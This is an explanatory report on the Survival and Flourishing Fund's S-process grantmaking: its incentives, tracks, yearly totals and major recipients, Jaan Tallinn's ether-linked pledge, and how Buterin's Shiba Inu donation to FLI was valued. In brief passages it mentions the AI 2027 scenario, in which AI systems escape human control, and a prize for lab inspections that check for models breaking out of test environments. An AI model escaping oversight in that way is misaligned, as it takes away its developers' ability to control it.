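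SFF calls the approach "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures to get a few large successes. It makes sense if the best projects look odd to most people at first, as AI risk work once did. Averaging opinions would rule out a project that one person understood well and five doubted. Hits-based giving suits a donor who can tolerate failures, and it works less well if the lone enthusiast is usually mistaken.

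The bias is weaker when there is plenty of money. In the example, a fifth step would go to Y whichever recommender directed it. Money was nearly that plentiful in the 2021 round. Any one of its six recommenders, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of good enough places to spend it, but together they spent almost all of it. An applicant that year could usually get a grant if one recommender thought it was better than keeping the money, even if nobody was passionate about it.

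This is more worrying if a project could do harm. Suppose A thinks Z is dangerous and wants to enter −20 for each step. Averaging would give Z nothing, but the S-process result would be the same as before, since A never has to fund Z and B still wants to. The 2021 recommender thought this was a serious flaw. One applicant in that round, and possibly two more, seemed harmful enough to veto, but the veto then available would only have kept the grant off the public list. The recommenders agreed unanimously to give up the veto, because a published grant that nobody had vetoed would have looked as if they all endorsed it.

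SFF has since made two changes that partly address the problem. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, which SFF marks with an asterisk. This warns other donors, but the organisation still gets the money. In 2024 two recommenders disowned a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own legal rules. All of that money came from recommenders in one track.

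The other change is an artificial participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everyone's curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. It accounted for about a tenth of the recommended money in both 2024 and 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, this included $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended in 2025 for FAR AI, a research nonprofit, but none of the $1.5 million recommended for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. Others may have funded SecureDNA so heavily that more money seemed unnecessary, so the zero doesn't prove that the average recommender thought little of it.

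Exaggeration doesn't work, but recommenders can gain by hiding their enthusiasm. Suppose A and B each direct one step, with A first. Both value project P at 10, A also values Q at 8, and B also values R at 8. If A is honest, A funds P and B funds R. If A pretends P is worth only 5, A funds Q and B funds P, so both of the projects A values get money. The 2021 recommender saw many such opportunities but believed everyone had tried not to use them.

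### What Tallinn still decides

In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who runs the charitable funding platform Manifund, Habryka said the donor can counter this kind of gaming because he decides last. Tallinn can look at the recommenders' reasoning, see whether anyone has been gaming the process, and send less money through that person. He also sees what another million dollars would buy before he commits it. Habryka considers this the main attraction for donors, who would otherwise have to hire staff and trust them with a large sum in advance.

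Tallinn probably used this freedom in the last two rounds with published results. SFF had estimated that the 2024 round would distribute $5 million to $15 million and the 2025 round $10 million to $20 million. The totals were $19.86 million and $34.92 million.

He can also change individual grants. SFF says that donors may fund organisations the S-process did not endorse, and that donors and recommenders can talk freely outside the process. Tallinn therefore delegates much of the work and judgement but keeps final authority. He helps to choose the recommenders, tells them his priorities, sets their influence and can overrule them. Recommenders in 2021 were unsure how to treat his views. They understood that he wanted their independent judgement, but also that they were giving away his money and should pursue survival and flourishing roughly as he understood them.

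### Speculation grants and matching pledges

Since a round takes more than half a year, SFF also has a faster route. People called speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, can approve a speculation grant at any time, and most recipients have the money within a month. If the later round recommends more than the speculation grant, the organisation receives the difference. Otherwise, it keeps the grant and gets nothing further. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, had already received $1.12 million of the $1.62 million that the 2024 round recommended for it, so about $500,000 remained to be paid.

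SFF tops up speculators' budgets when a later round settles their grants. This gives the speculators a reason to predict what the recommenders will like, although they don't know who the recommenders will be.

Speculators also control entry to the main round. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules, only applicants with a speculation grant are guaranteed consideration. A recommender can add another applicant by hand, but this is rare, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. A single enthusiastic recommender therefore has less power to get an unusual project funded than the allocation rule suggests, because the project must usually win over a speculator first.

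In 2025 SFF added matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to match other people's donations to an organisation at a set rate, up to a limit. With a pledge of $500,000 at a rate of 0.5, an organisation has to raise $1 million to collect the full amount. At a rate of 3, it has to raise about $167,000. SFF hopes this will attract more donors and make organisations less dependent on SFF's funding rounds.

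Applicants who agreed to take some of their funding as a matching pledge got a boost in the 2025 calculation, which counted the good that the outside money would do. The boost is reasonable if the pledge brings in donations that would otherwise have gone to nothing useful. If the donors would have given anyway, or given to a similar group, the boost counts a benefit that the pledge did not cause. Agreeing to a matching pledge is also a risk for an organisation with few other supporters. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025 depended on matching.

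### Separate tracks and themed rounds

Until 2024, each round had a single group of recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then renamed this the Main Track and added a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. The Main Track had six recommenders, and the new tracks had three each. *S-Process Tracks* (SFF, 2026) defines a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's life chances, and a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. SFF believes that AI could advance or damage both fairness and freedom. It argues that a consensus across party lines may neglect these values because people associate one with the left and the other with the right, so it chose recommenders who are committed to each.

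Applicants can flag their proposals for the Freedom or Fairness track, but recommenders in those tracks and the Main track may fund any eligible application. The tracks therefore serve more to assign readers to applications than to reserve money for a subject. SFF expected the Freedom recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but they directed $13.99 million. That is about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for each Main recommender and $0.6 million for each Fairness recommender. At least $2 million of the Freedom recommenders' money went to applications that did not target freedom. SFF acknowledged that recommenders had funded applications outside their own tracks so often that the tracks mattered less than planned.

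How much Tallinn defers to each recommender matters more than which track they are in. Recommenders get money to direct only through Tallinn's deferral values or his final changes, so he seems to have relied on the Freedom recommenders far more than SFF had forecast. In 2021 the recommender with the most money to direct had only about twice as much as the one with the least.

For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million and added three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. The last covers research on improving people's abilities, especially intelligence, so that they can keep pace with AI. Each themed round had an estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million, its own expert recommenders and an extra application form. The deadlines fell between 10 June and 8 July, and SFF expected to announce results by the end of November.

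In a themed round, unlike a track, recommenders consider only the applications assigned to that round, so they can't move the money to another cause. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wanted to support work that earlier rounds may not have funded, and the projects did not have to involve AI. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists an earlier single-subject round, from 2024, on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are features built into AI chips to check or limit how people use the chips.

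### How it works in practice

The quality of the allocations depends on the numbers that recommenders enter, and they have little time to work them out. In 2021 there were four meetings of several hours each, plus many hours of reading and calls, but only some applicants were properly investigated, usually by one person who didn't spend many hours on it. According to the 2021 recommender, a number of six- and seven-figure grants were made after remarkably little investigation. People relied on what they already thought of an organisation, or on what earlier funders had decided.

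The number of applications has since drawn complaints. Chen describes recommenders as having to read hundreds of them, and Habryka told him it was "insane" to want everyone to read everything. Habryka would let a recommender who knows nothing about biological threats leave those applications to someone else. The 2026 rules partly allow this, since recommenders must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant but need not evaluate them all, because SFF accepts that their time is limited. Skimming 300 applications at ten minutes each would still take 50 hours.

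The 2021 recommender suggested paying assistants to collect basic facts before a round begins and to check the recommenders' work. Survival and Flourishing Corp has tried to improve the software instead, and once advertised for an engineer at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. Habryka also mentioned an AI recommender that has taken part in every round, but the published results for 2024 and 2025 don't credit any money to it.

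### The reward for asking for more

The straight-line curve gives applicants a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose a recommender funds an organisation until the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. If the recommender thinks the organisation can use $200,000, the organisation gets $100,000. If it describes further plans and the recommender raises that figure to $400,000, the organisation gets $200,000, even if its original plans are no better.

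A recommender could correct for this by bending the curve so that it stayed high and then fell sharply near $200,000. The 2021 recommender considered this a hack, since it meant choosing the grant first and then finding a curve to produce it. Large grants can also encourage organisations to grow beyond what they can do well, because unspent money makes it harder to ask for more. Recommenders told a few recipients that they needn't hurry to spend the money, but didn't know whether this would help.

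SFF was already planning an update that would let recommenders enter any curve that never rises. They could then show directly that an organisation has a good use for its first $200,000 but only a weak use for the next. They would still have to decide where the drop comes, and the applicant's request is likely to influence them. Matching pledges may help a little, since an organisation that exaggerates its needs can collect the pledged money only if it also finds outside donors.

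### Confident voices

Recommenders can gain influence by arguing forcefully, though not by giving large numbers. The 2021 recommender found that what people said in meetings greatly affected the grants. A vague remark that an applicant might be incompetent could badly hurt its chances. Several organisations lost support after someone argued that they were harmful, even though nobody had a formal way to block them. Persuasion partly made up for the lack of vetoes, but it also made recommenders more cautious than the formula would suggest. Organisations did better if their plans were easy to explain and they had no embarrassing associations.

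Rejected applicants can't correct a mistaken impression, because SFF gives feedback only to organisations it recommends. SFF says they can apply again, because each annual round brings in new recommenders with different views. Recommenders may also publish their own notes and numbers, as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of any colleagues who want it. Outsiders can check some of the reasoning only when a recommender chooses to do this.

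### Conflicts in a small community

Many of the people qualified to judge work on AI risk also do it, so they know the applicants or work for them. When a recommender stands aside because of such a tie, the organisation loses less money than it would with an ordinary panel, since any other recommender can still fund it. In 2025, for example, MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were two of the six Main Track recommenders. The Main Track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while the three Freedom recommenders directed $1.56 million to it, as one would expect if Bourgon and Soares stood aside and someone else was enthusiastic. However, the 2021 recommender, who had to stand aside for Lightcone, believed that this had cost it a decent amount of money.

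Insiders have an advantage even when there is a vote on conflicts of interest. They hear about the rounds and learn what makes an application succeed, and a busy recommender can ask a friend about them. In 2021 more than half of the money went to groups that presented themselves as part of effective altruism, although SFF has no formal tie to the movement. Three of the six recommenders that year stayed anonymous, as did six of twelve in 2024 and three of twelve in 2025. Anonymity protects them from lobbying, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their connections.

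SFF has tried to broaden its pool of recommenders. It publicly asked for suggestions of new recommenders for 2026, and the tracks and themed rounds need people from other fields. Speculators may weaken the effect of these changes, since none of them are specialists for particular tracks or rounds. SFF has asked them to consider that projects it would not have funded in the past may now have a chance of funding.

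### The organisers and the wait

Habryka's strongest complaints concern SFF's management, which he calls risk-averse and opinionated. He told Chen that in 2026 SFF suddenly stopped all speculation grants to advocacy organisations. He said about 25 groups had expected these grants, and guessed that the delayed money came to between $3 million and $10 million. He also objected to a lifetime ban on applicants who do anything resembling advocacy of violence, which he said extended to jokes by fictional characters. He feared people would use the ban to settle political scores. Habryka has an interest in the matter because he was planning a competing platform and SFF has recommended grants to his nonprofit. But if his account of the freeze is right, SFF's managers can delay millions of dollars without changing anyone's value function.

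Chen, who has applied on Manifund's behalf, called SFF's application process the most complicated he had ever seen. Applicants had to give answers in several places and explain why they needed money quickly, even if they didn't, because SFF had combined the application with the request for a speculation grant to save them from filing the two separately. Chen also said that he still didn't quite understand how the S-process worked, even though he cared about funding methods more than almost anyone. SFF has published explanatory videos and a demonstration version of the app, but Habryka thinks SFF explains the mechanism better than the benefits.

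The long wait is harder to fix without changing the process. Chen argues that getting an answer in days instead of months can decide whether someone quits a job or hires a key employee, and that a funder reviewing its past grants won't see the opportunities lost to delay. Speculation grants help, but he considers them small compared with the main round. Habryka had already run a round called Lightspeed Grants alongside SFF's in 2023. He hoped to start his new platform in August 2026 with about $10 million and run it every quarter, keeping the rule that the donor moves last. Although Chen criticizes the experience, he thinks SFF produces "pretty good allocations year after year".

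## What the Survival and Flourishing Fund has paid for

SFF grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the charity that Tallinn had asked to "institutionalize" his giving. Critch co-founded BERI to help university researchers who study threats to human survival, and for a time it also gave away Tallinn's money. BERI then decided that a separate body should take over its grants to other charities, and Critch oversaw the change. According to SFF, BERI gave the new fund about $2 million in 2019, which had originally come from Tallinn.

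That money went into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and for two years SFF paid for many of its grants from this account. Those grants totalled about $2.9 million by the end of 2020, so the account must have received more money after BERI's gift. Since 2021, every grant on SFF's public list has had a named outside donor. SFF now describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects the applications, organises the judging and publishes the results, and the donors pay for the grants.

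SFF's totals are best read as what donors intended to give, because a recommended grant may not be paid. SFF warns that Tallinn may not complete a grant if the logistics are too difficult or slow, and organisations receive matching pledges only if they raise outside money.

### The other donors

Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune from the cryptocurrencies Ripple and Stellar, joined all four rounds in 2020 and 2021 and gave about $1 million in total. His first grants were small, with ten organisations sharing $250,000 in the first half of 2020. The Casey and Family Foundation gave $500,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure in the second half of 2021, the only round it joined. Tallinn was the only donor in the next three rounds.

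FLI joined in the second half of 2023, giving about $1.5 million to four groups. In 2024 it gave $1 million to the round on chip safeguards, and the biotech entrepreneur Blake Borgeson added $400,000. Most of FLI's wealth came from Buterin, so some of his meme-coin money probably reached researchers through a procedure built for Tallinn, who is also on FLI's board. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lists about $640,000 in earlier grants to FLI, made in 2019 and 2020, mostly from Tallinn and SFF's own account.

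These sums were all much smaller than Tallinn's. But in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, joined the round and took on $29 million of the recommended grants.

### The yearly totals

The table adds up the totals that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for each round, plus the grants a separate committee made in 2024.

| Year | Total | What it includes |
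|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | Two small rounds |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Two rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | Two rounds, with $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $40.6 million | Main round $19.9 million, chip round $4.1 million, Initiative Committee $16.6 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | One round |
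| 2026 | $63.6 million | Main Round only |

The 2019 figure is uncertain. SFF announced $2.01 million for the last quarter, but it lists $920,000 of grants for that quarter and $880,000 for the one before. The announced sum probably covers both quarters.

Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives a total of $152 million up to 2025. This is about right, as the announced figures add up to $162.7 million, or $153 million without Lightspeed, Habryka's separate programme, which SFF included in its 2023 total at Tallinn's request. Longterm Wiki's figure of $22.4 million for 2022 is too high, since SFF announced about $18 million that year and the grants on SFF's list add up to nearly the same amount. Longterm Wiki also calls the yearly sums SFF's revenue, although most of the money never belonged to SFF.

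Giving through SFF grew unevenly, from $2 million in 2019 to about $41 million in 2024. It more than tripled in 2021, fell slightly in 2022 and then more than doubled. Every round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded the top of SFF's estimate.

The 2024 total also includes grants from the Initiative Committee, which SFF set up that year to make grants without waiting for applications. The committee gave away $16.6 million of Tallinn's money, 41% of the year's total, outside the S-process, so its grants also matter in judging how much control Tallinn has given up. Its largest grant, $4 million, went to Mila, the Montreal research institute founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. The Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app, got $1 million. Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company HitRecord received $1.2 million for an AI safety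 project, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who was a Freedom Track recommender that year, received $200,000 as an "unconditional gift".

### The rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders | 12 | 12 | 12 planned |
| Tracks | Main, Freedom, Fairness | The same | The same |
| Donors | Tallinn | Tallinn | Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Largest recommendations | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $1.62 million; Center for AI Safety, $1.15 million; Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $1.08 million | AI Futures Project, $2.04 million; AI Policy Institute, $1.64 million; MIRI, $1.61 million | Lightcone Infrastructure, $3.68 million; Oath Technologies, $2.98 million; Atlas Computing, $2.78 million |
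| Share going to AI | About four-fifths | About 86% | Probably 85% to 90% |

The 2024 column leaves out the chip round and the Initiative Committee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reported that in that year's main round, the six Main Track recommenders directed $11.8 million, the three Freedom recommenders $3.3 million and the three Fairness recommenders $2.3 million. This split was much closer to SFF's plan than the 2025 split, when the Freedom recommenders directed almost as much as the Main Track.

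The AI share for 2025 comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which used the websites of all 89 recommended organisations to classify them by their work over the previous two years. Groups that plainly work on AI received $28.2 million, and adding every group that does some AI work raises this to $30.6 million. Its estimate is the midpoint, $29.4 million. Biosecurity came second with about $2.6 million. For 2026, groups that clearly work on other causes, such as longevity, biosecurity or feeding people after a global disaster, account for about $5.5 million, or 9%. Several others are hard to classify, so the estimate in the table is rough.

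Earlier rounds were more varied. In 2022 Tallinn paid $482,000 to Pronatalist.org, which wants people to have more children, $437,000 to the Center for Election Science and $20,000 to a cave exploration society. The grants have narrowed since then partly because several groups that used to work on other risks have moved into AI.

SFF had planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including $14 million to $28 million in the Main Round, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The Main Round alone came to $63.64 million, more than twice its upper estimate. In late November, SFF's list did not yet include the themed rounds.

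Moskovitz accounts for nearly all of the increase over 2025. Tallinn's share of the listed grants, including $9 million in matching pledges, is about $34.1 million, slightly less than SFF expected him to give in 2025. The two men also backed different groups. Moskovitz gave $1 million to Dovetail, which does mathematical research on AI agents, while Tallinn gave it $19,000. Tallinn pledged $2.2 million to METR, which tests AI models, and Moskovitz gave it nothing. Two donors can use the same evaluations and make very different grants because each decides how much to trust each recommender.

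Recommenders also had more proposals to consider in the 2026 round, about 200 compared with about 120 in 2025. About 115 received a grant or pledge. Before the results were out, one of the recommenders wrote *SFF is very suboptimal*, which calls the funding decisions "moderately good". The author guessed that they achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget. One reason given for the shortfall was that recommenders paid too little attention to how long an applicant's cash would last and whether another funder would step in. Another recommender from the round endorsed the criticism. These opinions are informed, but nobody has measured the results of the grants.

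### What four recipients did with the money

Most SFF grants are for "general support", so recipients can spend them as they like. The money can rarely be traced to a particular piece of work, unlike some of FLI's project grants. But a few groups have received so much that their main output gives some idea of what Tallinn funded. The table includes matching pledges and, for 2024, Initiative Committee grants.

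| Year | Lightcone Infrastructure | METR | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | $690,000 | – | – |
| 2021 | $1.94 million | – | – |
| 2022 | $1.00 million | – | – |
| 2023 | $2.14 million | $3.25 million | – |
| 2024 | $2.43 million | $204,000 | $505,000 |
| 2025 | $1.31 million | $548,000 | $2.04 million |
| 2026 | $3.68 million | $2.20 million | $1.31 million |
| Total | $13.2 million | $6.2 million | $3.8 million |

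The AI Futures Project is a small research group that forecasts how AI may develop. It received its first SFF grant in 2024, mostly from the Freedom Track. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then escape human control, which found a large audience outside the field. A reader of Tallinn's 2024 giving report thanked him there and wrote that the project had got off the ground "in significant part" because of him. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended more money for the project than for any other group: $1.535 million outright and another $500,000 if it could find matching donors. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had been a Main Track recommender in 2024. That track supplied only $71,000 of the first grant, as one would expect if he had recused himself.

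METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's nonprofit. Tallinn's $3.25 million grant in early 2023 was among the largest made through the S-process up to then, and the team became an independent organisation later that year. METR gives AI models practical tasks to see what they can do without human help, and is best known for measuring the length of the tasks they can complete. Tallinn gave much less in the next two rounds. Nearly two-thirds of his 2026 support is a matching pledge.

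Lightcone Infrastructure has probably received more through SFF than anyone else. It runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley called Lighthaven. Its head, Habryka, helped to invent the S-process. In 2021 Tallinn also gave $898,000 to support Critch's research at Berkeley. Recommenders judged both applications under SFF's conflict rules, and both men had done well-known work in the field, but they have clearly benefited from a system they helped to design.

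Some recipients pass the money on. In these cases, SFF's recommenders choose another group of grant-makers and leave the final selection to them. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received $2.8 million from Tallinn over three rounds. *July 2021*, a report by Asya Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on one set of payments, records that the fund received $675,000 from him and made 18 grants worth $982,469. Bergal chaired the five-person committee, and Habryka was a member.

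Tallinn's speculation grants delegate the choice in much the same way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) wrote on his blog, in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities more or less as he saw fit, and he invited applications. The programme has grown a great deal since, and speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026 alone.

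### From research towards regulation

Tallinn publishes his priorities, and SFF passes them to the recommenders, who are free to ignore them. His priorities have shifted from technical research towards regulation, and so have his grants.

In the second half of 2020 his two largest grants went to Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ($779,000) and to MIRI ($543,000), both for research. The largest in the two 2022 rounds went to the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, which were researching how to make AI systems safe. In 2024 the largest recommendation in the main round was for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI laws. In 2025 the largest was for the AI Futures Project and the second largest for the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and presses for regulation. The institute's S-process grant rose from $142,000 to $1.64 million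 in a year. MIRI's was the third largest, but by then MIRI had largely given up mathematical research and was campaigning for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

The change was more gradual than these examples suggest. Tallinn had been paying for policy work since at least 2021, when the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank then listed as Alpenglow Group, received $1.9 million over two rounds. He has also continued to fund technical research, including with the $4 million for Mila. Some of the work involves both. In 2024 Tallinn, FLI and Borgeson spent about $5 million on chips with built-in safeguards, including $900,000 from the Initiative Committee for prototypes. Developing the chips is an engineering problem, but their main purpose is to let governments enforce limits on AI.

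Five groups that received a total of $4.9 million in 2025 are missing from the 2026 results: MIRI, the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project. All five try to influence policy or public opinion. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that SFF adopted confusing eligibility rules to keep advocacy from taking a large share of the money, which is consistent with Habryka's account of frozen grants. The groups may also have chosen not to apply, or SFF may not have listed their grants yet. Campaigning was not completely excluded, because PauseAI Global, which organises protests for a halt to frontier AI development, received $1 million from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz.

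### The pledge tied to ether

Tallinn (2020), in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, made a public commitment for the five years from 2020 to 2024. The minimum for each year was

20,000 × the lowest price of ether that year

Ether's lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, so Tallinn had to give at least 20,000 × $718.11 = $14,362,200. His grants that year were 53% above the minimum. In 2024, when ether's lowest price was $2,100, his grants were 21% above that year's minimum.

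Using ether's lowest price of the year made the promise easy to keep, because Tallinn could have met the minimum by selling 20,000 coins at any time that year, apart from taxes and trading costs. But one bad day in the market could cut the minimum for the whole year, and recipients didn't know the final figure until December. They also shared in ether's gains, and the minimum almost tripled between 2021 and 2024 without any new promise from him. The formula did not include his shares in AI companies.

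The pledge ended in 2024, and Tallinn has continued to give without announcing a new formula. A reader asked whether he had a plan for giving away the rest, given how soon he thought advanced AI might come. Tallinn replied that he had none because his forecasts were too uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". In an earlier exchange about funding software, he acknowledged that almost any attempt to improve the distant future might backfire, because its effects depend on a long chain of events.

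### Gifts outside SFF

SFF's list covers most but not all of Tallinn's giving. In 2024 it included about $39 million of his grants, while he reported giving $51 million. Some of the difference may be due to timing, as grants recommended in one year often go out in the next.

In 2020 Tallinn also gave 350 ether to Faculty AI, a London company he had previously invested in, for work on everyday problems of AI such as biased algorithms, poor transparency and threats to privacy. Fortune (2020) called the gift unusual because it was a donation rather than an investment, and because Tallinn normally worried about superhuman AI. He also helped fund the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of more than $10 million that started in late 2023. Its other backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, which does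 not give his share.

Tallinn recently backed a prize for getting the leading AI companies to inspect one another before they release models. Independent supervisors would oversee the inspections, which would look for security failures, such as a model leaking from the laboratory or breaking out of the closed environment in which its developers test it. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which also develops SFF's software, is offering between $5 million and $20 million. Tallinn has promised the first $5 million and will add one dollar for every two from other donors, up to another $5 million. The prize would reach its maximum if other donors gave $10 million.

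## How donated Shiba Inu tokens became dollars

Musk promised dollars, and Tallinn measured his pledge in ether, which has a large, active market. Buterin's gift to FLI was much harder to value because it came in Shiba Inu, a joke coin less than a year old, and he had no idea how much of it anyone could sell before the price collapsed.

### How Buterin came to own half of a meme coin

An anonymous developer called Ryoshi launched Shiba Inu in August 2020 as an imitation of Dogecoin, an older joke coin with a dog for a logo. Ryoshi created a thousand trillion tokens and gave about half of them to Buterin. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, quote the explanation in Ryoshi's mock white paper, the "woofpaper": "There is no greatness without vulnerability." Ryoshi wrote that the coin would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell.

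Buyers had some reason to think Buterin wouldn't sell his Shiba Inu tokens. He already owned about $1.3 billion in ether, and the coin's website described his tokens as "burned", or permanently out of use, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*. The makers of at least two other dog coins, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, also sent him half of each coin's supply.

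Buterin had been sent tokens for publicity before. In a June 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a project called Tellor had put about $50,000 of its tokens into his wallet around the end of 2020, and that its supporters then claimed on Twitter that he was a supporter too. He sold the tokens publicly as soon as he found out. He said Shiba Inu's makers were "more clever" because they sent theirs to his cold wallet, which is a wallet whose private key, the long number that controls the coins, is kept offline. The key was on a laptop in Canada, and Covid travel restrictions kept him from reaching it. He didn't know whether the makers had planned this or been lucky.

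Dogecoin rose to a total value of about $50 billion in early 2021, and speculators looked for another dog-themed coin that might also rise. Two large exchanges, OKEx and Binance, began to offer Shiba Inu, and on 10 May its price reached a record $0.000035 (Fortune, 2021). At that price, Buterin's half was worth more than $17 billion on paper.

Buterin decided it would be a waste to leave the coins where they were. As a backup, he had written down two numbers that added up to the private key, each on its own piece of paper. He had one with him, and his family in Canada read him the other over the phone. He typed both into a new laptop, then spent two days setting up a safer wallet for his 325,000 ether, since using the old key on an ordinary computer would expose everything it controlled.

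### What he sold and gave away

Buterin began selling on Wednesday 12 May. The Block counted sales of 660 billion SHIB, 140 billion Akita Inu and 43 billion Dogelon Mars on Uniswap, an automated exchange that runs on Ethereum. These sales raised about 2,400 ether, or just under $10 million. He also withdrew 13,291 ether that was already in Uniswap's trading pools, which brought his total to 15,719 ether, then worth about $63 million.

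Buterin gave away over 16,000 ether. GiveWell received 13,292, worth about $53 million, and MIRI received 1,050, worth about $4.2 million. The Methuselah Foundation, which works on extending lifespans, received 1,000, and CryptoRelief and a charter cities group received 500 each. Buterin also gave tokens to some charities. CryptoRelief received 50.6 trillion SHIB, worth about $1.1 billion on paper.

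The price of SHIB fell by about a third within a day, although Buterin had sold only about 0.1% of his tokens. Holders had learned that the "burned" half of the supply could be sold, and that a charity with good reason to sell now held a large block of it. Some holders accused Buterin of betraying them. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that for each complaint he saw about ten people who were pleased that their gamble had turned into a gift to the public.

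On Sunday 16 May, Buterin destroyed most of his remaining SHIB by sending more than 410 trillion tokens to an address that nobody can spend from. CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021) valued them at $6.7 billion. In a note attached to a transaction, he said he was burning 90% of his remaining SHIB and would send the other 10% to a charity he had yet to choose. Like CryptoRelief, it would try to prevent large-scale loss of life, but "with a more long-term orientation".

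### Making the token counts agree

Reports differ on how Buterin divided the tokens. When Lex Fridman introduced him in June 2021, he said that Buterin had burned 90% of the tokens and given 10% to India, which would have left nothing for FLI. The figures are consistent with a gift to FLI if the 90% refers only to the tokens that remained after the India gift.

| What Buterin did with his SHIB | Tokens | Share of his holding |
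|---|---|---|
| Sold for ether, 12 May | 0.66 trillion | 0.1% |
| Gave to CryptoRelief, 12 May | 50.6 trillion | 10% |
| Destroyed, 16 May | About 410 trillion | 81% |
| Set aside for a second charity | About 45 trillion | 9% |
| Total | About 506 trillion | 100% |

This matches what Buterin said a few weeks later, that he had donated about 20% and "dumped" 80%, by which he must have meant the burn. He also said a second group had received a batch of tokens, but he wouldn't name it because he thought it wanted to make its own announcement.

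The second group was almost certainly FLI, which fits the description in his note. If FLI received 45 trillion tokens, the value it reported for the gift works out at about $15 per million tokens, close to the price of about $16 implied by the burn a few days earlier. FLI disclosed the gift in a European Union lobbying register in 2023, but the gift drew little notice until Politico published *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024).

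Buterin's March 2026 account, given when he distanced himself from FLI's political campaigns, is broadly right, but it makes his own sales sound larger than they were and understates the tokens' paper value. He recalled that they were worth more than $1 billion, but in 2021 he had put the figure at about $7 billion. U.Today's retelling implies that Buterin himself turned FLI's share into half a billion dollars, but he gave FLI tokens, and the cash came from later sales.

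In 2026 Buterin recalled expecting FLI to get at most $10 million to $25 million. He had sounded less certain in June 2021, when he said that he had had "no idea" whether the market would crash after $1 million of sales or $10 million, or could even absorb $200 million.

### Why the paper value was not cash

The paper value of a holding is the number of tokens multiplied by the price in the latest trade. That trade may have been tiny, and its price doesn't show how much money buyers have ready for a large sale.

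Uniswap makes this easy to calculate. It has no list of offers from buyers and sellers. People trade with a pool that holds both coins, and the software sets the price. Suppose that a pool has *x* tokens and *y* dollars (in practice, ether worth that much). Leaving aside a small fee, the software accepts any trade that keeps the product *x* × *y* the same. A seller who adds *d* tokens brings the total to *x* + *d*, so the dollars in the pool must fall to *xy*/(*x* + *d*). The seller receives the difference:

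*y* − *xy*/(*x* + *d*) = *yd*/(*x* + *d*)

If *d* is very small compared with *x*, the proceeds are close to *d* times the quoted price, *y*/*x*. As *d* grows, the proceeds approach *y*, all the money in the pool. The table shows what happens if the pool starts with $10 million on each side.

| Quoted value of the tokens sold | Cash received | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $99,000 | 2% |
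| $1 million | $909,000 | 17% |
| $10 million | $5 million | 75% |
| $100 million | $9.1 million | 99.2% |
| $665 million | $9.9 million | 99.98% |

The sale in the last row is about the size of FLI's gift. Tokens quoted at $665 million would have brought in about 1.5% of that sum and left the coin practically worthless. To get $25 million, FLI would have needed a pool with about $26 million on each side. Buterin may not have done this calculation, but the estimate he remembers making is reasonable for someone picturing a quick sale on Uniswap.

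Buterin's gift of 49 trillion Akita Inu tokens to Gitcoin, which funds work on Ethereum, had the same problem. The tokens had a paper value of $443 million, but The Block estimated that they would fetch only about $5 million on Uniswap. By the formula, a single pool would pay that much if it held about $5.1 million on each side.

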